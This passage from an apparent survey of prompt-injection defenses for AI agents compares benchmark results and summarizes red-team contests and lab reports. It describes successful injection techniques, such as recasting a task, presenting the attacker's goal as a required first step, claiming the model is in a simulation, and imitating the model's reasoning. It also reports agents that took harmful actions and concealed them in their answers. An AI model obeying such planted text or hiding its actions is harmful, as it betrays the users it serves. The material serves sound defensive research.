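The next table compares the defenses on both benchmarks, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent and adaptive attacks from AutoDojo. Liu and colleagues supplied both sets of figures for their own context-aware detector, and Ma and colleagues supplied both for ROPE. For the other defenses, the AgentDojo figures come from Ma and colleagues and the AgentDyn figures from Liu and colleagues.

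| Defense | AgentDojo: clean utility | AgentDojo: attack success, static / adaptive | AgentDyn: clean utility | AgentDyn: attack success, static / adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% / 52.4% | 46.7% | 50.0% / 35.1% |
| Spotlighting | 59.6% | 51.7% / 46.8% | 36.7% | 47.3% / 34.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 63.2% | 54.2% / 49.4% | 36.7% | 48.4% / 35.6% |
| DataFilter | 64.9% | 12.6% / 33.4% | 40.0% | 22.4% / 31.8% |
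| PIGuard | 43.9% | 0.0% / 28.0% | 20.0% | 4.2% / 17.8% |
| Protect AI | 47.4% | 7.2% / 15.4% | 0.0% | 7.1% / 13.2% |
| Context-aware detector | 57.6% | 0.0% / 8.0% | 36.7% | 3.5% / 8.6% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% / 7.7% | 6.7% | 10.3% / 8.2% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 2.6% / 6.4% | 18.3% | 3.4% / 9.9% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 6.4% / 4.4% | 43.3% | 2.1% / 2.9% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% / 0.0% | Not tested | Not tested |

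Progent looks like one of the best choices on AgentDojo, where it lowers clean utility by 3.5 points. On AgentDyn, the agent completes 4 of 60 tasks with Progent, compared with 28 without a defense. Li and colleagues found that Progent has trouble choosing the right permissions when there are many tools, and its mistakes build up during a long task until it has blocked almost everything useful. With DRIFT, which relies on its first plan, the agent completes 11 of the 60 tasks.

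A defense can keep an agent from completing the user's tasks and still let attacks through. With Protect AI's filter, the agent completed none of AgentDyn's clean tasks, yet 13.2% of adaptive attacks succeeded. With Progent, the attack success rate was also higher than the agent's clean utility. This is probably because AgentDyn's attacker goals are simple by design, while its user tasks are long. Low clean utility therefore doesn't account for every low attack success rate.

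ROPE and the context-aware detector offer the best balance on AgentDyn. Xinhang Ma led the work on both AutoDojo and ROPE and co-wrote the paper on the detector, so tests by an unrelated group would be valuable.

Small differences in the table shouldn't determine the choice of defense. Ma and colleagues ran their tests only once, and their AgentDyn results sometimes differ a lot from those in the table. Against an undefended GPT-4o-mini, their adaptive attacks succeeded 59.1% of the time, compared with 35.1% for Liu and colleagues. Both papers found the same clean utility for Progent and DRIFT, so their large utility losses are more certain.

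Speed matters too. On AgentDyn, tasks took 2.7 times as long with Progent as with no defense, and 3.2 times as long with DRIFT or DataFilter. With the context-aware detector, they took only about 5% longer than with no defense.

### Results for newer models

GPT-4o-mini is old and unusually easy to attack. Ma and colleagues ran the same AgentDojo cases on four other models. The table compares an undefended agent with one protected by PIGuard.

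| Model | Clean utility, no defense | Attack success, no defense, static / adaptive | Clean utility, PIGuard | Attack success, PIGuard, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 58.6% / 52.4% | 43.9% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 50.4% / 34.7% | 33.3% | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89.5% | 22.6% / 16.5% | 45.6% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 6.9% / 8.7% | 47.4% | 5.1% |
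| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 0.3% / 1.8% | 47.4% | 0.8% |

One of the 389 static attacks and seven of the adaptive attacks succeeded against an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5. Any defense would therefore have scored almost perfectly on the static attacks with this model. PIGuard reduced the number of successful adaptive attacks from seven to three, but the agent completed 27 of the 57 clean tasks, down from 40. Most developers would probably consider that a bad trade. With Progent, two adaptive attacks succeeded and the agent completed four fewer clean tasks than it did without a defense.

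Newer models can still be unsafe. DeepSeek-v4-Flash completed more clean tasks than any other model in the table, but with no defense it carried out more than a fifth of the static attacks. The larger DeepSeek-v4-Pro carried out fewer than 10% of them. With PIGuard, DeepSeek-v4-Pro resisted every static attack, but its clean utility fell from 89.5% to 54.4%, and 8.2% of adaptive attacks still succeeded.

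Li and colleagues suspect that many newer models have trained on AgentDojo's standard attack text, so they based their main comparison on older ones. If they are right, a low static score may partly reflect familiarity with the test. The low adaptive score for Claude Haiku 4.5 is better evidence of resistance, because AutoDojo wrote new attack texts. But AutoDojo learns by comparing successful and failed attempts, so it has little to compare when a model resists nearly everything. Seven successes in 389 cases could mean that the model is very hard to attack, or that six rounds were too few to find a good approach.

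## Testing defenses with strong attackers and human red teams

AutoDojo's simulated attacker had six rounds and no information about the defense it faced. A criminal who expects to profit may spend weeks on one target and read the paper that describes its defense. To test a defense against that much effort, researchers use far more computing power or recruit a red team, a group of people who attack a system with its owner's permission.

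### Ten injection defenses that failed

*The Attacker Moves Second*, by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested ten defenses against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. The researchers gave the attacker a lot of computing power because they don't consider a defense secure if a cluster of ordinary hardware can beat it in a day.

They used four kinds of attack. The first calculates from a model's internals which changes to a text would help. The second trains a language model to write attacks by rewarding it for good ones. The third is a search that keeps the best attacks found so far and has a language model produce variations on them. The fourth relies on people, and more than 500 took part in an online competition. For each defense, the researchers chose the method they expected to work best. These are the results of the automated attacks on nine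 of the injection defenses:

| Defense | Automated attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Search | Above 95% |
| Sandwiching | Search | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI, Prompt Guard and Google's Model Armor | Search | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Search | 71% |
| MELON, when the attacker doesn't know about it | Search | 76% |
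| MELON, when the attacker knows how it works | Search | 95% |

AgentDojo's static attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and sandwiching, and 2% against Meta-SecAlign. The tenth defense, DataSentinel, failed in every case. The successful text redefined the model's task from judging whether a passage was positive or negative to sorting spam, without telling the model to abandon its original task.

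The rows aren't directly comparable, because the researchers followed each defense's original test where they could. StruQ's test only required the model to print a certain phrase, while the AgentDojo tests required harmful tool calls. The search also received each filter's confidence score, which many real attackers would not have. Even so, the 71% success rate against PIGuard is far above the 28% that AutoDojo achieved with a weaker agent model, GPT-4o-mini, so the earlier figure was not an upper limit.

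The human attackers found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting, 178 on sandwiching and 69 on MELON. On a subset of scenarios and defenses that both people and the automated search attempted, the search succeeded in 69% of cases and the people collectively succeeded in all of them. A defense can therefore survive an automated test and still have weaknesses that people will find. The result doesn't show that a typical person does better than the search, because it compares hundreds of people with one program.

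Many of the successful texts looked harmless. One that beat sandwiching presented the attacker's goal as a step the agent had to complete before the user's task, so repeating the user's request gave the agent no reason to refuse. One that passed Protect AI's filter read like a note about office record-keeping. The researchers doubt that filters could flag such texts without raising many more false alarms, but they still think filters are useful against unsophisticated attacks.

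Earlier in 2025, Zhan and colleagues had broken eight defenses with adaptive attacks. Together, the two studies are strong evidence against trusting a low score on static attacks.

These results provide much less evidence about structural defenses, because none of the 12 defenses tested in *The Attacker Moves Second* was a dual-LLM design, an information-flow system such as CaMeL or FIDES, or a permission check such as Progent. A similar attack search against CaMeL might still corrupt details such as an account number, but CaMeL's design should prevent it from adding an action to the plan.

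### A contest to hijack an email assistant

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest that Microsoft and its partners ran with defenses switched on. Participants wrote emails to a simulated assistant that could send mail. To succeed, an email had to be among those the assistant retrieved, get past any detector, and make the assistant send a particular message to a particular address. In the hardest version, the message also had to include a confidential figure from another email.

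The participants knew which defense they faced and how it worked, but they couldn't see the assistant's replies, its system prompt or the exact name of its email tool. After each attempt, they learned which steps had succeeded. Over two phases between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 people made 461,640 submissions containing 208,095 different texts.

Fewer than 1% of the first phase's submissions succeeded. Detectors flagged about half of all submissions, and the assistant called its email tool in response to about 19% of the flagged emails but only 4% of the others. Softening a request to get it past a detector apparently also makes the agent less likely to follow it.

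The next table compares three detectors. The classifier is Microsoft's Prompt Shield, TaskTracker is the task-drift detector from *Get my drift?*, and the judge is an ordinary language model prompted to look for injections. The first column covers the hardest version of the task with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant, and the second averages over all versions in the first phase. For the last column, Abdelnabi and colleagues reran the original detectors on every first-phase email that had triggered the tool.

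| Detector | Teams that eventually succeeded | Average submissions before a team's first success | Attacks detected in the rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60% | 89 | 60.4% |
| TaskTracker | 44% | 159 | 76.1% |
| Language model judge | 32% | 506 | 99.4% |

The judge missed only 6 attacks in 1,000, yet almost a third of the teams that tried to get past it succeeded. The detection rate counts every attack equally, including many that participants had aimed at other defenses. The team success rate measures how often attackers succeed when they keep working on one target, which is closer to what a defender needs to know.

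With spotlighting alone, 53% of teams succeeded at the same task, but only 17% did with all the defenses together. For the second phase, the organizers strengthened the detectors, added warnings to the system prompt and blocked emails that resembled earlier attacks. After that, no team succeeded against GPT-4o-mini with all the defenses on. Because the organizers made these changes together, nobody can tell which one mattered most.

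This result seems to conflict with *The Attacker Moves Second*, which found that stacking filters did not solve the problem, but differences between the tests could explain the conflict. The contest's stack included a language model judge and a detector that reads a model's internal state, both much harder to beat than the text classifier. Its participants also never saw a confidence score, while the automated search had access to one. Five weeks without a success is good evidence that the stack was hard to beat under those conditions, but some other attack might still have worked.

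Abdelnabi and colleagues later replayed the contest's attacks, without the detectors, on models the contest had not included. An attack counted as successful if the model made the unauthorized tool call.

| Model alone | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% |
| GPT-5 mini | 47% |
| Meta-SecAlign 70B | 32% |
| GPT-5 with high reasoning | 22.8% |

On existing agent benchmarks, attacks succeeded against GPT-5 at most 0.2% of the time, but the contest attacks succeeded more than a fifth of the time. Nobody had adapted them to GPT-5, and the emails containing them arrived as low-ranking tool output. The contest attacks were more varied than benchmark templates, and many read like ordinary office mail.

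Newer models did better in a small follow-up. GPT-5.4 wrote 500 new attacks using a list of techniques drawn from the contest. Of these, 90 (18%) worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 10 (2%) on GPT-5.2. GPT-5.4 had no chance to revise the attacks that failed, so a persistent attacker could probably succeed much more often.

### Thirteen models in one competition

The largest published comparison of models under human attack comes from the security company Gray Swan, working with AI companies and the British and American governments' AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and that 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer screen. An earlier competition, described in *Security Challenges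 in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), had 44 scenarios but also let participants attack as the user, so its results combine direct attacks with indirect prompt injections.

In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. In one scenario, a user asks for urgent emails, and a planted message gets the agent to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so the user has no reason to look further.

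Attackers succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.3% against Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.8% against Kimi K2 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI's GPT-5 models were also among the more resistant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored similarly on a test of scientific reasoning, so general ability doesn't explain the gap. Dziemian and colleagues think a model's family and training matter more.

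These rates are lower than the usual attack success rate because they count only attacks that the agent also concealed. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in roughly half of those. Claude Opus 4.5 concealed about a quarter of its harmful actions, which implies that it took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts. A user who reads the agent's answer carefully might notice the actions it didn't conceal, but the agent may already have sent the money by then.

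In other respects the competition favored the attackers, who could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which tool call they needed. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are in a single turn. That bound is reasonable for outsiders with little information, but less so for an attacker who can study the same product from their own account.

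The researchers then replayed 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The set was slightly smaller for three models that can't process images and for the version of Kimi K2 without reasoning.

| Model | Replayed attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16% |
| Kimi K2 with reasoning | 30% |
| Kimi K2 without reasoning | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% |
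| Nova 1 Premier | 51% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 53% |

These rates are higher than those in the competition because every replayed attack had already worked on at least one model. Success also depended heavily on which model an attack had originally worked on. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, while none of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL succeeded on Opus 4.5. A developer who tests an agent with attacks collected from weak models may learn very little about its resistance to stronger attacks.

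Some attacks worked across scenarios and models with hardly any changes. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical texts telling the model that it was inside a simulation with its own controls. Together, these texts succeeded in 21 scenarios and on 9 models. Across the competition, the most successful technique was imitating the model's own reasoning, which is consistent with Ye and colleagues' finding that models identify who is speaking largely by style. However, the technique's lead over others was small, and most of the models had their reasoning switched off.

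Dziemian and colleagues conclude that developers need defenses in the surrounding system as well as models trained to resist attacks, but their competition didn't test such defenses. Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times in 2026, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a new three-week contest aimed at production agent harnesses. This contest should come closer to showing how complete products perform.

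### What the laboratories report

AI companies also attack their own models before and after release. OpenAI's post on hardening its Atlas browser describes an automated attacker, a language model trained by reinforcement learning. The attacker can test a draft injection in a simulator, which returns the browser agent's reasoning and actions, and then revise the draft. In OpenAI's example, the user wants an out-of-office reply, but a planted email makes the agent send the user's resignation. OpenAI uses attacks found this way to train the agent and adjust its other safeguards.

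This attacker gets more feedback than an outsider would, so OpenAI can find some weaknesses before outsiders do. But a model trained on one attacker's discoveries may score well against that attacker and still fail to resist people who think differently.

OpenAI has also built an automated attacker called GPT-Red, which learned through self-play. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's August 2026 figures. In a direct attack, the user tries to override higher-ranking instructions. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, the other two GPT-5.6 models. The direct figure therefore understates the risk when an agent reads a stranger's email.

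The 2.94% also depends on which attacks OpenAI chose. Chang and colleagues' rewritten AgentDojo attacks succeeded far more often against the same Luna model.

Anthropic's February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6 are more useful for a developer because they measured the model with and without added safeguards. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attack attempts failed against the model in a restricted coding environment, even without added safeguards. When the same model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

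The safeguards helped, but changing what the agent did made a much larger difference. An overall score for Opus 4.6 would have been misleading about both kinds of agent.

Anthropic's later models appear much more resistant. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded in 129 test scenarios against a browser agent using Claude Opus 5, which was released in July 2026. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8, 2.6% for Claude Mythos 5 and 2.8% for Claude Fable 5. The browser result is for Anthropic's own software, so a developer who connects Opus 5 to a different browser may not get the same protection.

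Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, calls Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model so far on an external benchmark of indirect injections. It also reports, from a separate assessment of the model's behavior, that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorization it can't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. This is a reason for caution, since the email in OpenAI's compliance-system example relied on such a claim.

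### What repeated attempts do

The Opus 4.6 results show how much a success rate can depend on the number of tries. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |

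Reducing the chance per attempt to a tenth gives the defender about ten times as many attempts before the same risk builds up.

Measured success rates rise more slowly over repeated attempts than the formula predicts. At 17.8% per attempt, an attacker targeting Opus 4.6 should have had a 95% chance of success after 15 attempts, but the measured rate was only 78.6% after 200. Gray Swan's competition shows the same pattern. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 across 37 scenarios, or roughly 324 per scenario. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, they should have broken about 80% of the scenarios, but they broke only 13 (35%).

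The likely reason is that some tasks are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an agent does 100 kinds of task. In 10 of them, each attack has a 10% chance of success, and in the other 90 no attack works. The average success rate is 1%, but after 100 attempts on every task, the attacker will have broken about 10 tasks, not the 63 we would expect if every attack had a 1% chance. More attempts would add nothing. The average also doesn't show which 10 tasks are weak, and this is what the developer most needs to know, because the agent needs tighter permissions or a confirmation step for those tasks.

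Attackers who learn from earlier attempts can raise the risk, as the search in *The Attacker Moves Second* did. In Gray Swan's competition, by contrast, the share of attempts that succeeded stayed roughly constant for each model, so participants as a group showed little sign of improving or running out of ideas.

An attacker can also try one text on many agents. If a planted web page has a 0.5% chance of hijacking each agent that reads it, and 10,000 agents do, the attack will succeed about 50 times on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. Fifty successes would earn $150 if each agent made a payment as small as the one for Zscaler's $3 license, but an attack that steals passwords needs to succeed only once.

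Microsoft's contest had no penalty for failed attempts, whereas a real company could block a sender after a few suspicious emails. Blocking would make it hard to send the 506 emails that teams needed, on average, before they first beat the language model judge. But attackers who can open their own account with the same product can do most of their testing there, and the victim's company might see only the email that works.
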